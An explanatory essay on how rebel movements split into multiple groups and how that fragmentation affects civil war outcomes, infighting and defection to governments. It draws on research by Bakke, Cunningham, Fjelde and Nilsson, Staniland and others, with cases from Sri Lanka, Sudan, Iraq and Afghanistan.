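# Fragmentation of rebel movements and its effect on civil war outcomes

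## What rebel fragmentation is and how it is measured

A civil war is an armed conflict within a state between its government and organised opponents who want to replace that government, change how it rules, or take territory from it. Many of these opponents fight as insurgents, in small, lightly armed bands that ambush and hide because they would lose an open battle with the army. Fearon and Laitin (2003) argued that small numbers of rebels can practise insurgency successfully in the right conditions, so a few people with intense grievances may be enough to start a war. Because an armed group can start with so few people, several can form in the same war, and this happens in many civil wars.

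A rebel movement consists of all the organisations that claim to act for the same people or cause against a state. A group is one organisation within that movement that has its own leaders and answers to no higher command. Fatah and Hamas, for example, are two groups in one Palestinian movement. Fragmentation is the degree to which a movement is divided, and cohesion is the opposite end of the same scale. Whether division weakens rebels depends a good deal on the kind of division and on what counts as weakness.

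### Why researchers wrote about "the rebels"

For a long time, most research on civil war assumed two actors, the government and the rebels. *How civil wars end*, a post on the University of Oxford's politics blog, says this assumption came from generalising from the wars that scholars knew best. In the American and Chinese civil wars, two recognised and organised armies faced each other.

There was also a practical reason. Much of the work around 2000 compared countries. Fearon and Laitin wanted to know why civil war breaks out in some places and not in others, which requires facts about each country in each year, such as its wealth or terrain, but not a count of its rebel groups. Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour (2012) also point out in *A Plague of Initials* that it takes a lot of work to establish how many organisations a single movement had, how they were tied together and how strong each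 was over time. Their title comes from George Orwell, who arrived in Barcelona during the Spanish civil war expecting a united front against fascism and found a confusing array of parties and unions known by their initials.

Between about 2006 and 2012 the picture changed. In 2006 David Cunningham published an article on how long civil wars last that treated the separate parties as veto players, meaning parties able to keep a war going until they accept the settlement. In 2008 Lotta Harbom, Erik Melander and Peter Wallensteen presented a dataset that broke each conflict down into pairs, with the government on one side and a single rebel organisation on the other. This was a large improvement, though a list of such pairs still leaves out what the rebel groups do to each other. Then in 2012 one issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* carried both Pearlman and Cunningham (2012), in *Nonstate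 Actors, Fragmentation, and Conflict Processes*, and Cunningham, Bakke and Seymour (2012), in *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow*. (This Cunningham is Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham, not David.)

By the time *A Plague of Initials* was published, researchers were using the word "fragmentation" to mean different things. Some counted groups, some looked for splits in existing groups, and others asked whether the groups shared institutions. The paper was an attempt to combine these approaches.

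### The three dimensions

Bakke and colleagues treat fragmentation as three separate scales: the number of groups, the strength of the institutions that bind them, and the distribution of power among them. They leave out infighting (armed conflict between groups of the same movement), defection and the wrecking of peace talks. Fragmentation may cause these, but researchers can't test whether it does if the definition already includes them. Some divided movements also never have infighting.

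One measure of fragmentation is the number of organisations in a movement. An organisation counts if it recognises no higher command, has its own leadership, members and resources, and makes demands about the status of the people it claims to represent. Unarmed organisations such as political parties and trade unions can count, and the organisations can disagree with each other. Corsican organisations, for example, all want to change the island's position within France, but they differ over how much power the French government should give up, how to get it and who should then hold it. Clan ties and quarrels between leaders have increased the number of these organisations as much as any stated disagreement over aims.

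Institutions that link rebel groups, such as fronts, joint committees and governments-in-exile, are measured on the second scale, by their breadth and depth, and are not counted as additional groups. Breadth is the share of the movement that an institution includes. Depth is how far it constrains its members, for instance through rules that are monitored and enforced. The Palestine Liberation Organization united many groups, but its breadth was limited because Hamas stayed outside it. A loose alliance may be broad but have no depth if its members can ignore any decision they dislike.

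Institutions that link rebel organisations can become so strong that the organisations form a single group. Bakke and colleagues count organisations as separate as long as each has its own command. In South Africa, the African National Congress (ANC), the Communist Party and the trade union congress worked together ever more closely but stayed independent, so they count as three organisations. The armed force Umkhonto we Sizwe was at first an independent organisation with members from the ANC and the Communist Party. The ANC gradually absorbed it as its armed wing, after which it no longer counts separately.

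The war over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region of Soviet Azerbaijan, illustrates how institutions can bring armed groups together. When fighting began in 1988, as many as fifty paramilitary groups fought on the Armenian side, and the authorities in Armenia and Karabakh had different aims. In late 1992 a State Defense Committee took over, used the region's existing bureaucracy to mobilise resources, and drew the militias into a regular army. Azerbaijan never managed to organise its own militias, partly because their leaders cared more about power in Baku. Bakke and colleagues credit much of the Armenian victory of 1994 to this difference. But a single case chosen as an illustration cannot show how much of the victory came from institutions and how much from other factors, such as help from newly independent Armenia.

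Movements with the same number of groups can differ in how power is distributed among them. Five groups may be equally strong, or one may dominate four much weaker ones. This distribution can change greatly within a few years, as it did in Kosovo in the 1990s.

In the early 1990s the Democratic League of Kosovo (LDK), a pacifist party, dominated the Albanian movement against Serbian rule. It won unofficial elections in 1992 by a landslide, organised a boycott of state institutions and set up a parallel state for Kosovo's Albanians. Its more militant rivals were weak. In 1997 a small number of militants around the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) launched an insurgency, and for a short time no organisation clearly led the movement. Within a year popular support had moved to the KLA, both in Kosovo and in the diaspora. The KLA then gained access to arms depots in neighbouring Albania, and in 1999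 it benefited most from NATO's intervention. After the war the United Nations administration insisted on multi-party politics, former KLA commanders founded competing parties, and power spread out again.

Counting organisations alone would miss most of what happened in Kosovo, which also shows why power is hard to measure. The LDK was strong because people voted for it and accepted its authority. Once war began, weapons and foreign support mattered more. Ranking the groups by share of the vote would have put a different one first than ranking them by share of the fighters. Bakke and colleagues suggest that researchers could infer power from events such as elections, splits and battles. This helps historians, but it is risky for anyone trying to explain victory, because power inferred from winning a battle cannot then explain the win.

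### A worked example with invented numbers

Political scientists have a standard way to turn a list of shares into one number, which they often use for parties in a parliament. Take two imaginary movements with five groups each. In the first, one group has 80% of the fighters and the other four have 5% each. In the second, every group has 20%. Square each share and add up the results:

- First movement: 0.80² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65
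- Second movement: 5 × 0.20² = 0.20

The sum is the probability that two fighters drawn at random come from the same group, if the same fighter can be drawn twice. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the effective number of groups, which is about 1.5 for the first movement and exactly 5 for the second. Both movements have five groups, but the first is close to what researchers call a hegemonic movement, in which only one group has significant power.

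If the big group in the first movement splits into two groups with 40% each, the plain count rises only from five to six. But the sum of squares falls to 0.33, and the effective number doubles to about 3.

The formula does not account for institutions or for the size of the movement. Five equal groups score 5 whether they share a joint military council or shoot at each other, and whether the movement has two hundred fighters or two hundred thousand. Bakke and colleagues ask for less precision in measuring power. They would settle for knowing whether one organisation dominates, or whether there are one, two or several centres of power, and they accept a wide margin of error in order to include power at all.

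### How common divided movements are

Most of the numbers in this field come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden, so its counting rules matter. The *UCDP Dyadic Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) defines a state-based armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which fighting between two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. At 1,000 deaths, the conflict becomes a war. Each pair of a government and one rebel organisation is a dyad, so a government that fights three groups over the same issue is in one conflict with three dyads.

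The threshold of 25 deaths applies to each dyad separately. Pettersson explains in a footnote that if two groups each fight the government and each fight kills 20 people, UCDP records no conflict, but it does record one if a single group's fight with the government kills 25. The data are therefore most likely to miss rebels who have split into small groups, which is a problem for research on fragmentation.

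When a group splits, UCDP treats the larger part as the old group and the splinter as a new one. If the sizes are unclear, it treats the part under the original leader as the old group. When two registered groups form a tight coalition under a new name and conduct joint military operations, UCDP records a new organisation. If a registered group takes in one that was never in the data, UCDP still counts it as the same group, though its name may change. For example, the PRA, a Ugandan group, became the NRA when it joined with the much smaller UFF.

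With these data, Walter (2019), in *Explaining the number of rebel groups in civil wars*, found that half of all civil wars between 1946 and 2015 had a single rebel group and the rest had several. Bakke and colleagues cite Michael Findley and Peter Rudloff's finding that splintering occurred in almost half of all civil wars since 1989. This is a different measure, because a war that two groups start separately has several groups but no split. Movements for self-determination, which seek autonomy or independence, appear even more divided. Most of those since the 1960s have had more than one organisation, and often many more, though that count includes unarmed organisations.

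Walter's figure of one half may also overstate how many *movements* are divided. UCDP allows each state only one internal conflict over government per year, so groups seeking national power on behalf of different peoples are counted in the same conflict. In Walter's analysis, the two factors that most consistently predicted more rebel groups were the size of the discontented population and the number of ethnic or religious groups in the country. Some of these wars probably involved several movements rather than one that had split.

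Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, and the other 57 were between governments and rebels inside the country, as OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) reported. At most 13 of those 57 reached 1,000 deaths, and a small conflict has few deaths to spread over several groups that must each pass 25. Walter's half therefore may not hold for all 57, so it doesn't follow that nearly 30 governments face divided opponents.

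Oxford Research Group's *The New New Civil Wars* gives very different figures, with an average of 8 rebel groups per civil war in 1950 and 14 in 2010. If half of all wars have one group, the average can reach 14 only if a few wars have an enormous number of groups or the count uses a much looser definition of a rebel group. The increase is easier to believe than the averages themselves. Longoni (2021), in *How civil conflicts end*, also cites the growing number of rebel groups over the last three decades as one reason civil conflicts have become harder to resolve.

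Valid counts of the same conflict can differ widely, as they do in Myanmar, where many armed groups are fighting the military government that took power in a coup in 2021. UCDP records five civil conflicts there, according to *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026). ACLED, an organisation that logs individual violent events, lists over 1,200 distinct armed groups in its *Conflict Index* and ranks the country's conflict as the most fragmented in the world. It includes any armed group that took part in at least one violent event, whatever the group was fighting for, and most of the groups it lists in Ecuador are gangs. The groups in Myanmar range from a few dozen fighters to tens of thousands, as the German research institute SWP (2026) notes, and many have little in common beyond their rejection of the coup. The effective number is meant to show how many groups are serious contenders for power, which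 a raw count of 1,200 does not.

### What counts as an outcome

"Does fragmentation hurt the rebels?" is really several questions, because studies measure different results:

- **Government victory:** the state defeats the rebels.
- **Rebel victory:** the rebels take the capital, or the territory they fought for.
- **Settlement:** the parties sign an agreement that ends the fighting.
- **Low activity:** fighting continues but kills too few people to pass the threshold, so the conflict drops out of the data with no winner and no deal. UCDP has a separate category for this.
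- **Duration:** how long the war lasts before it ends in one of these ways.
- **Recurrence:** whether fighting starts again afterwards.

A finding about one war outcome does not carry over to the others, so a study that reports only fewer settlements does not show whether division helped or hurt the rebels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 wars against united rebels end in a settlement, but only 20 of every 100 against divided rebels do. If the ten wars that make up the difference end in government victory instead, division has hurt the rebels badly. If they end in rebel victory, it has helped them, and if they fade into low activity, it is hard to say who gained.

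A long war is also easy to misread as a sign of rebel failure. Syria's rebels were notoriously divided, and their war against Bashar al-Assad lasted more than thirteen years. In late November 2024, several rebel groups began an operation that Schwab's *Armed Group Constellations in Multiparty Civil Wars* describes as a limited response to government bombardment. It ended with Assad's fall. The war therefore supports the claim that divided rebels fight long wars, but it also shows that they can win them.

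The counting rules can also mislead researchers about whether a conflict has ended or recurred. Suppose a group whose war with the government kills 40 people a year splits into two equal halves that fight on as before, with 20 deaths each. Both fall below UCDP's threshold, so the conflict drops out of the data, and a researcher may record that it ended in low activity even though the fighting has not eased. Researchers can also miss a recurrence when factions form new groups. In eastern Congo, factions of groups that had signed the 2003 peace settlement later broke away and helped to create two new rebellions, the CNDP and the M23. Each has its own number in the UCDP data, so a researcher who follows only the original signatories would conclude that the peace had held.

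### The dual contest and the two problems of bargaining

Whether a rebel movement has five groups or one matters to the government and the rebels largely because of what Cunningham and colleagues call the dual contest. Each group struggles against the state for a goal it shares with the rest of the movement, while also competing with the other groups for private advantage.

If a movement wins independence, everyone gets it, including people who never fought, but the ministries, army commands and money go to whoever leads at the end. A leader who expects the movement to win anyway may therefore care more about who delivers the victory than about winning sooner. This is one source of infighting. It can also lead a group to prefer a minimum winning coalition, an alliance just strong enough to win, over a larger and safer one in which it would have to share more. Some groups also disagree sincerely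 about goals or methods. They may want independence where others would accept autonomy, or reject violence where others rely on it. Outsiders often find it hard to distinguish these disagreements from contests for power, since a leader seeking private advantage has good reason to present the dispute as one of principle.

The dual contest also makes it harder to reach a deal with the state. Two difficulties exist even when the rebels are united.

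The first is the commitment problem, which arises when one party cannot credibly promise not to exploit another once it becomes stronger. Suppose a government offers autonomy if the rebels disarm. Both sides would prefer this to more war, but the rebels know the government could take the autonomy back once they disarm, so they keep fighting. When the rebels are divided, the government also has reason to doubt their side of the deal, because the group that signs cannot make promises for the other groups and may not stay in charge. A 1996 deal between Belgrade and the LDK, for example, would have depended on a party that had lost its leading position by 1998.

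The other difficulty is the information problem. Each side knows more about its own strength and determination than its opponent does, and each has a reason to exaggerate. The government may offer too little because it mistakes a real threat for a bluff. If it faces five groups, it has to judge whether each one is bluffing, work out which could wreck an agreement, and guess which the population would follow. The groups have an extra reason to overstate their support because they are trying to impress each other's followers.

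Cunningham (2013), in *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, argued that more divided movements make both problems worse and should therefore end up in civil war more often. Using annual data on the internal structure of self-determination movements, she found that the more divided ones were much more likely to see a civil war break out and to be in one in any given year. This finding concerns whether wars happen, not who wins them, and it may not apply to movements that want to take over a whole country. Bakke and colleagues, including Cunningham, also accept that violence is as much a cause of fragmentation as a result of it, so some of these movements may be divided because they have been at war.

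## Why rebel groups fight each other and why some join the government

Infighting uses up fighters and weapons that rebels could have used against the state, yet it is common. In 2012, Hanne Fjelde and Desirée Nilsson published the first global study of fighting between rebel groups. It covered 88 groups that were each fighting a government in a conflict that involved at least one other rebel group. Between 1989 and 2007, 25 of the 88 also fought another rebel group in clashes that killed at least 25 people in a year.

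The dual contest explains why a leader might want a rival gone, but not why the two fight instead of agreeing on how to share power, or why groups that have tolerated each other for years suddenly stop.

### How rivalry turns into war

Groups in the same movement usually recruit from the same population, ask the same villages for food and information, and look for bases in the same limited number of areas that the army can't easily reach. Each new group leaves less for the others. In Nagaland, in north-east India, one faction of a separatist organisation taxed goods passing through the Dimapur area and used force against two other factions that challenged its control there. In Myanmar's Shan region, two armed groups fought over opium fields and drug routes, and between 200 and 700 rebels died in the first half of 1990.

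Rebel groups also compete to be included in negotiations. A government that wants to concede as little as possible may make a deal with some groups and ignore the rest, so a group can lose heavily if a rival settles first. In Burundi in 1997, fighting broke out between a strong Hutu rebel group, Palipehutu-FNL, and a weaker one, the CNDD. Palipehutu-FNL was reportedly angry that the CNDD had decided to start talks with the government.

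An example with invented numbers shows how a rebel group can gain from attacking another, even when the attack makes their movement less likely to win. Two groups together have a 40% chance of winning independence and would then share power equally, so each has an expected share of 20%. If the stronger group destroys the weaker one, the chance of independence falls by a quarter, to 30%, but the survivor would keep all the power, so its expected share rises to 30%.

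Both groups should prefer a deal to fighting each other. If the stronger group were promised 80% of the power after a victory, it could expect 32% without fighting the weaker group, which could expect 8% instead of nothing. But neither can rely on the other to keep the deal. The weaker group may grow, and by the time of victory it might have enough fighters to insist on half. The stronger group could accept the deal and attack later. This is the same commitment problem, here between two rebel groups with no court or police force to enforce the deal.

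A rebel leader who expects to be weaker next year has a reason to attack a rival this year, while one who is already stronger can wait until an attack is less risky, perhaps because the rival has lost its foreign sponsor or the government's army is busy elsewhere.

If the attack succeeds, the survivors on the losing side can disband, flee, submit to the winner or find a protector. Often the only protector strong enough is the government they have been fighting. They no longer have anything to gain from a rebel victory, and it may be dangerous for them if the winners intend to kill them, so even a poor offer from the government looks good.

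### How the kind of division affects infighting

Not all divided movements fight among themselves. Bakke and colleagues used their three dimensions of fragmentation to predict where infighting is most likely and what form it will take.

| Kind of movement | Expected chance of infighting | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Many groups, weak institutions, power spread evenly | Very high | Small local clashes across the whole movement, with no clear winner |
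| Few groups, weak institutions, power spread evenly | Lower | Clashes that pull in all the groups and their supporters, possibly on a large scale |
| Many groups, strong institutions, power spread evenly | Lower | New groups challenge the institution, or members leave it and fight |
| Many groups, weak institutions, one dominant group | Lower | Local but decisive attacks involving the dominant group and selected rivals |

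More groups should mean more infighting, partly because there are more pairs that could fight. Two groups form one pair, five form ten, and ten form 45. If each pair had a 5% chance of fighting in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of any infighting that year would be 5% with two groups, about 40% with five and about 90% with ten. In real movements the pairs are not independent, since one fight can easily set off others.

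Institutions should reduce the risk of rebel groups fighting each other because they give rivals a way to settle disputes and can punish those who break the rules. A dominant group can also keep order by deterring or absorbing weaker groups.

Darfur, in western Sudan, fits the prediction about the number of groups. When the rebellion there began in 2003, it had two main groups, the Sudan Liberation Army and the Justice and Equality Movement. They clashed several times, but their leaders contained the fighting. In 2005 and 2006 the Sudan Liberation Army broke into numerous factions, partly over a peace settlement, and the Justice and Equality Movement also split. Fighting then spread across Darfur, mostly in isolated, indecisive clashes between small splinter groups.

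Bakke and colleagues use Chechnya, which declared independence from Russia in 1991, to show how institutions affect infighting. A broad Chechen National Congress held the nationalist organisations together in 1990 and 1991, without significant infighting. In 1993 President Dzhokhar Dudayev dissolved the parliament, the main institution linking the factions, and his supporters and opponents began to clash. The Russian invasion of December 1994 reunited most of the factions. After the war ended in 1996, former commanders ran against each other for president, and the losers soon turned on the winner. In 1997 and 1998 warlords were fighting all over Chechnya.

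However, the Chechens fought each other when the Russian army was absent and stopped when it arrived, so the outside threat may explain as much as the institutions do. Bakke and colleagues say they chose their cases to illustrate the predictions, not to test them.

### More factions, more violence of every kind

Cunningham and colleagues tested the prediction about the number of factions on a random sample of 21 self-determination disputes between 1960 and 2008. Disputes with more factions had more fighting between factions, more attacks by factions on civilians of their own ethnic group, and more violence against the state.

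The last result suggests that division does not simply distract rebels from their enemy. Cunningham and colleagues attribute it to competition among factions for political relevance. When one faction used violence, others became more likely to do so, and when a new faction appeared, the existing ones responded with violence. A faction that does nothing while its rivals attack the army may lose recruits and donors to them.

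A government that faces many factions may have to deal with more attacks, at least for a while. These attacks may not bring the movement closer to its goal, since a group that wants attention may choose a spectacular target with no military value. Civilians of the same ethnic group also suffer, because the factions are fighting over their support, and one faction may see a family that feeds another's fighters as an enemy.

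### Which groups fight their rivals

Fjelde and Nilsson studied which rebel groups fight each other in wars that have several. Their data cover 37 conflicts and have 752 entries, one for each group in each year. In 67 entries, about 9%, the group fought another rebel group and the fighting killed at least 25 people that year. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic changes the odds of an event when the others stay the same.

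| Characteristic | Yearly risk without it | Yearly risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug cultivation in the conflict zone | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Group has a third or less of all rebel troops | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| State has weak political institutions | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Group has about two thirds or more of all rebel troops | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Group controls territory | 0.6% | 1.4% |

These risks are far below 9% because they describe a group that is otherwise typical. The estimates are also imprecise. Drug cultivation adds 2.7 percentage points to the risk, but the plausible range is 0.3 to 10.6 points.

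Rebel groups that control territory are more likely to fight their rivals, and Fjelde and Nilsson argue that this is because these groups have more to lose. Their taxes, recruits and food come from that territory, and the army isn't there to punish them for attacking a rival. Rebel groups also fight each other more where the state is weak. If the state is falling apart, the other groups may matter more than the government for who ends up in power. In Afghanistan, militias and warlords fought many of their fiercest battles with each other between 1992 and 1996, when the government had lost nearly all its power.

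Drugs were associated with more fighting between rebels, but gemstones with somewhat less, although both are valuable and easy to steal. Perhaps groups that are busy mining have less time to fight. Groups with support from a foreign government had almost four times the odds of fighting other rebels, and groups that recruited along ethnic lines had about three times the odds.

Fjelde and Nilsson found no significant effect of the number of groups, which seems to contradict Cunningham and colleagues. They suggest that the results differ because the samples do, since theirs covers all kinds of civil conflict and leaves out unarmed organisations. The threshold of 25 deaths probably matters too, since it excludes many of the small clashes that Bakke and colleagues expect in very divided movements.

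The results for strong and weak groups are also harder to interpret than they look. The study calls a group weak if it has a third or less of all rebel troops, so in a war with four equal groups, all four are "weak". The finding therefore mixes lopsided movements with evenly divided ones. This makes it less clear that strong groups attack because they can win, while weak ones are easy targets or have a lot to gain. Fjelde and Nilsson also could not tell who attacked whom, and they included fights between rebels from different conflicts in the same country, which are not strictly infighting.

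### Windows of opportunity and vulnerability

Static characteristics like these can't explain why two groups go to war in one year and not the year before. To explain the timing, the political scientist Costantino Pischedda argues in *Conflict Among Rebels* (2020) that groups fight rivals from their own ethnic group in two situations. A window of opportunity opens when a group can easily defeat a rival and become the movement's only serious force. A window of vulnerability opens when a group is rapidly losing power relative to a rival and risks an attack before it falls further behind.

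In this theory, rebel groups are more dangerous to each other when they share an ethnicity. Two Kurdish groups can recruit each other's supporters and replace each other, but a Kurdish group and an Arab one mostly can't. The winner of a fight between groups of the same ethnicity also gains more, because it can take over the loser's recruits and villages.

Pischedda traced decisions in insurgencies in Iraqi Kurdistan, Eritrea and Tigray, then looked at Lebanon, Sri Lanka and Syria. He also tested statistically whether groups of the same ethnicity fight each other more often. A reviewer from the Peace Research Institute Oslo found plenty of evidence for the windows, but did not think the different methods fitted together as well as the book claims.

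The theory risks circularity, because after a successful attack it is easy to say that a window of opportunity was open. The claim is informative only if there is evidence that the attackers saw the opportunity beforehand, so Pischedda's reconstruction of their decisions matters more than the number of wars that fit his theory.

The theory also has to account for groups that attacked rivals while the state was much stronger than either. One example is Sri Lanka in 1986. Several armed groups there wanted a separate state for the Tamils, a minority concentrated in the north and east of the island. Until the mid-1980s these groups skirmished over recruits and territory. Then the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (the Tamil Tigers) set out to destroy the others. In April and May 1986 they attacked a rival called TELO, killed its leader and at least a hundred of its members, and hunted down the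 rest. In December they attacked another group, the EPRLF.

The Sri Lankan state had far more soldiers and weapons than the Tigers. But its army in the northern city of Jaffna was largely stuck in its camps, and an internal feud had just weakened TELO. The Tigers could defeat TELO in days, before anyone could take advantage of the fighting. This fits the window-of-opportunity explanation well, and also Fjelde and Nilsson's result on territory. The important factor was the army's strength on Jaffna's streets in those weeks, and its total size was a poor guide to that.

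Bakke and colleagues use the same history to support their prediction about dominant groups. Infighting did fall once the Tigers were dominant, and they switched to assassinating selected opponents, but their rise had been extremely bloody. A movement with one dominant group may have little infighting because that group has already killed its competitors.

Algeria is harder to explain. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its war for independence from France in November 1954. Its main rival was the Algerian National Movement (MNA), which followed the veteran nationalist Messali Hadj. The two groups fought each other even though France had around 400,000 soldiers in Algeria by 1957, many times the number of rebels. In 1955 FLN fighters destroyed an MNA force in the mountains of Kabylia, and in May 1957 they killed about 300 people around Melouza, where villagers supported the MNA.

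Roughly 4,000 Algerians died in France itself as gunmen from the two groups attacked each other in cafés, hotels and streets. Hundreds of thousands of Algerians worked in France, and the group that controlled the community could collect dues from them every month. Competition for resources therefore explains this violence well. The absence of the state does not, because the government controlled Paris and Lyon, even if the Algerian mountains could be considered beyond its reach. Assassinations in cafés also differed from normal battles because they required no territory and exposed few fighters to the police.

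Evans (2023) examined two more cases of this kind, the fighting between the Official and the Provisional IRA in Belfast between 1969 and 1980 and the war among Kurdish revolutionaries in Turkey between 1974 and 1980. He chose them because existing theories struggle to explain why rebels fight each other when they face a strong state that could exploit the quarrel. The Belfast feuds never killed 25 people in a year, so a study with Fjelde and Nilsson's threshold would have missed them even if it had covered those years. A strong state may therefore keep infighting small without preventing it, which could account for some of the apparent effect of weak states on infighting.

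### Why the losers turn to the government

Members of an ethnic rebellion who join the state face contempt from their own community and may be killed by former comrades. Staniland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, argues that lethal competition between rebel groups matters more in explaining why they switch sides than the usual explanations, which are that the government offered them something or that they never agreed with the other rebels. He calls this process fratricidal flipping.

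Staniland developed the theory from the Sunni insurgents in Iraq who changed sides, then examined it in Kashmir and Sri Lanka, partly through fieldwork. These wars are useful cases because some groups defected and others did not, and the same group could be loyal in one year and defect in another. Fighting among the rebels was the main trigger for defection. Government policy helped defectors become pro-state militias but was secondary, and deep ideological disagreements mattered surprisingly little.

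In a post for the politics website Good Authority, written while he was still developing the idea, Staniland described serious killing between factions as a point of no return. Until then, a weaker group can still hope to share in the movement's victory, but afterwards its rival may be a greater danger than the army. The government may not need to offer defectors big political concessions, because they mainly want weapons and protection.

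The Tigers' victims behaved much as the theory predicts. Survivors of TELO, the EPRLF and another group called PLOTE later worked with the Indian troops who were in Sri Lanka from 1987 to 1990, the Sri Lankan army, or both. In Algeria, the MNA commander Mohammed Bellounis accepted French weapons and money in 1957, after the FLN had hunted his men for two years. In Kashmir, the Ikhwan, a militia of former insurgents, joined Indian forces in the mid-1990s after the dominant group, Hizbul Mujahideen, had attacked its rivals.

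Attacks by fellow rebels make defection to the government more likely but do not guarantee it. Most of the MNA never went over to France, and the Jammu Kashmir Liberation Front, another of Hizbul's rivals, gave up armed struggle in 1994 without joining the Indian side. To defect, a group also needs a government willing to take it in and followers who will accept the change.

*Militias as a Tool for Encouraging Ethnic Defection* uses evidence from Iraq and Sudan to argue that governments often set up militias of former rebels to encourage defection, whereas most research treats these militias as a place to put people who have already defected. Once a militia exists, fighters thinking of leaving can see a force with pay, weapons and people from their own community.

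Lee Seymour's 2014 article on Sudan uses both rivalry and patronage to explain why factions join the government. Rivalries lead factions to look for outside help, and government patronage, meaning money, weapons and positions, provides it. It is hard to say which cause matters more, because if one is always present, the other will seem to explain every defection. The order of events can help separate the two causes, and it differs among the three best-known defections.

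### Sudan, 1991

The Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA), led by John Garang, was the main rebel group in southern Sudan. It lost its most important sponsor and its safe bases across the border when the Ethiopian government fell in May 1991. In August, commanders led by Riek Machar and Lam Akol announced that they were removing Garang. They failed, and the SPLA split. In November, Machar's forces and allied Nuer fighters attacked the area around Bor, where most people were Dinka like Garang, and killed about 2,000 civilians.

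The Machar faction wanted full independence for the south, while Garang officially wanted a reformed and united Sudan. Yet Machar's faction accepted weapons from the government in Khartoum, which was fighting to prevent independence. This is a strong example of Staniland's point about ideology. His point about fratricide fits less well. The faction was already in touch with Khartoum before the worst of the killing, so the split and the search for weapons happened at roughly the same time.

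The SPLA suffered serious military losses in 1992, when government troops retook a string of towns, including Torit, which had been its headquarters. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues, 2013), a discussion of Fotini Christia's theory of wartime alliances, Pischedda says the split and the realignment that followed contributed to the government's successes. The split was only part of the reason for these losses, because the loss of Ethiopia would have hurt the SPLA even if it had stayed united.

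But Khartoum did not win the war. The SPLA recovered later in the 1990s with help from neighbouring states, and Machar rejoined it in 2002. A peace agreement in 2005 led to the south's independence in 2011. Many fighters had refused to defect with their commanders, which helped limit the damage. Zachariah Mampilly, another contributor to the roundtable, reports that many southerners who were not Dinka stayed in the SPLA, and that many ordinary fighters left the breakaway faction because they could not accept an alliance with Khartoum.

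### Sri Lanka, 2004

Colonel Karuna, who commanded the Tamil Tigers in eastern Sri Lanka, broke with the leadership in March 2004, during a ceasefire with the government. Mampilly mentions incentives from the government in Colombo, but also long-standing resentment among eastern Tamils. They had supplied more of the Tigers' troops and suffered much heavier casualties than northerners, but had too few places in the leadership.

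In April the Tigers attacked Karuna, and within days he had sent most of his fighters home. His remaining men then worked with the Sri Lankan army. The open alliance with the state came after the quarrel, the attack and the defeat, which is close to the sequence Staniland describes. Mampilly, who was in eastern Sri Lanka at the time, recalls extensive and gruesome killings between eastern Tamils on opposite sides of the split. Here too, many eastern Tamils stayed loyal to the original organisation.

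The split hurt the Tigers much more than the 1991 split hurt the SPLA. They lost a major source of recruits, and the army gained allies who knew their routes, hiding places and methods. Government forces drove them out of the east in 2007 and destroyed them in 2009. In the five years between the split and the final defeat, the government also greatly enlarged its army, its navy sank ships that carried the Tigers' weapons, and more foreign governments banned them. Pischedda's claim that the split facilitated the offensive therefore seems about right. Karuna's defection made the victory easier, but there is no way of knowing whether the government would have won without it.

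### Anbar, 2005 to 2007

Anbar, an overwhelmingly Sunni province in western Iraq, was a centre of the insurgency against American forces after 2003. Local Sunni insurgents fought there alongside al-Qaeda in Iraq, but the alliance broke down as al-Qaeda took over smuggling routes, tried to dictate to the tribes and killed sheikhs who resisted. Some tribes near the Syrian border fought al-Qaeda in 2005. In September 2006, sheikhs around the city of Ramadi formed an alliance against it, later known as the Awakening, and cooperated openly with American troops.

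Staniland built his theory from this case, so it cannot also count as an independent test. A paper published by Brookings (2016) offers a competing explanation, arguing that the civil war between Sunnis and Shia explains the timing. Sunni insurgents had bombed Shia mosques, and Shia militias responded with ethnic cleansing that routed the Sunnis in Baghdad. With a Shia victory certain, the Sunnis turned to the United States for help.

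Fratricide is the more convincing trigger in Anbar, where there were few Shia to carry out ethnic cleansing and the first tribes to fight al-Qaeda did so before the worst of the battle for Baghdad. The Brookings account better explains later events in and around Baghdad, where Sunnis were losing neighbourhood after neighbourhood and urgently needed American protection. In both accounts, the defectors turned to an old enemy because a nearer one had become more dangerous.

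The Awakening spread to other provinces, and by 2008 about 100,000 men were serving in local forces that the Americans paid. Violence fell steeply. Pischedda calls the change of sides in Anbar a key turning point that prepared the way for a sharp drop in insurgent activity across Iraq. But the United States also sent about 30,000 more troops in 2007, known as the surge. Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro compared the timing of the Awakening and the surge in different parts of Iraq and concluded that neither would have been enough without the other. Al-Qaeda had defeated earlier tribal revolts by killing their leaders, but the extra troops could now protect new defectors.

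The Iraqi government never fully trusted these fighters and gave permanent jobs to only some of them. Al-Qaeda in Iraq survived and later became the Islamic State, which took the Anbar cities of Fallujah in 2014 and Ramadi in 2015.

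## How wartime alliances form and break: Afghanistan and Bosnia

Changing sides was routine in Afghanistan in the 1990s, whereas in Sudan, Sri Lanka and Iraq it was a major event in a long war. Almost any two of Afghanistan's four main groups fought each other at one time and side by side at another. The journalist Dexter Filkins compared the war to pickup basketball, where players join a different team for each game. His phrase "shirts today, skins tomorrow" is also the title of the article by Cunningham and colleagues.

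Staniland's explanation of side-switching doesn't fit the Afghan war well. He describes serious killing between rebels as a point of no return, but the Afghan groups killed many of each other's fighters and then became allies again. The political scientist Fotini Christia spent two years researching in Afghanistan and Bosnia to find out why.

### Why a group leaves the winning side

Christia argues in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012) that each group in a war with several armed parties wants to win but fears winning as the weaker partner in an alliance. It faces a commitment problem because nobody can make the stronger partner share power after the victory, or even spare the weaker partner's leaders. Weaker partners therefore often leave an alliance that is about to win, even though this prolongs the war. Each group would prefer to belong to a minimum winning coalition, an alliance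 just strong enough to win.

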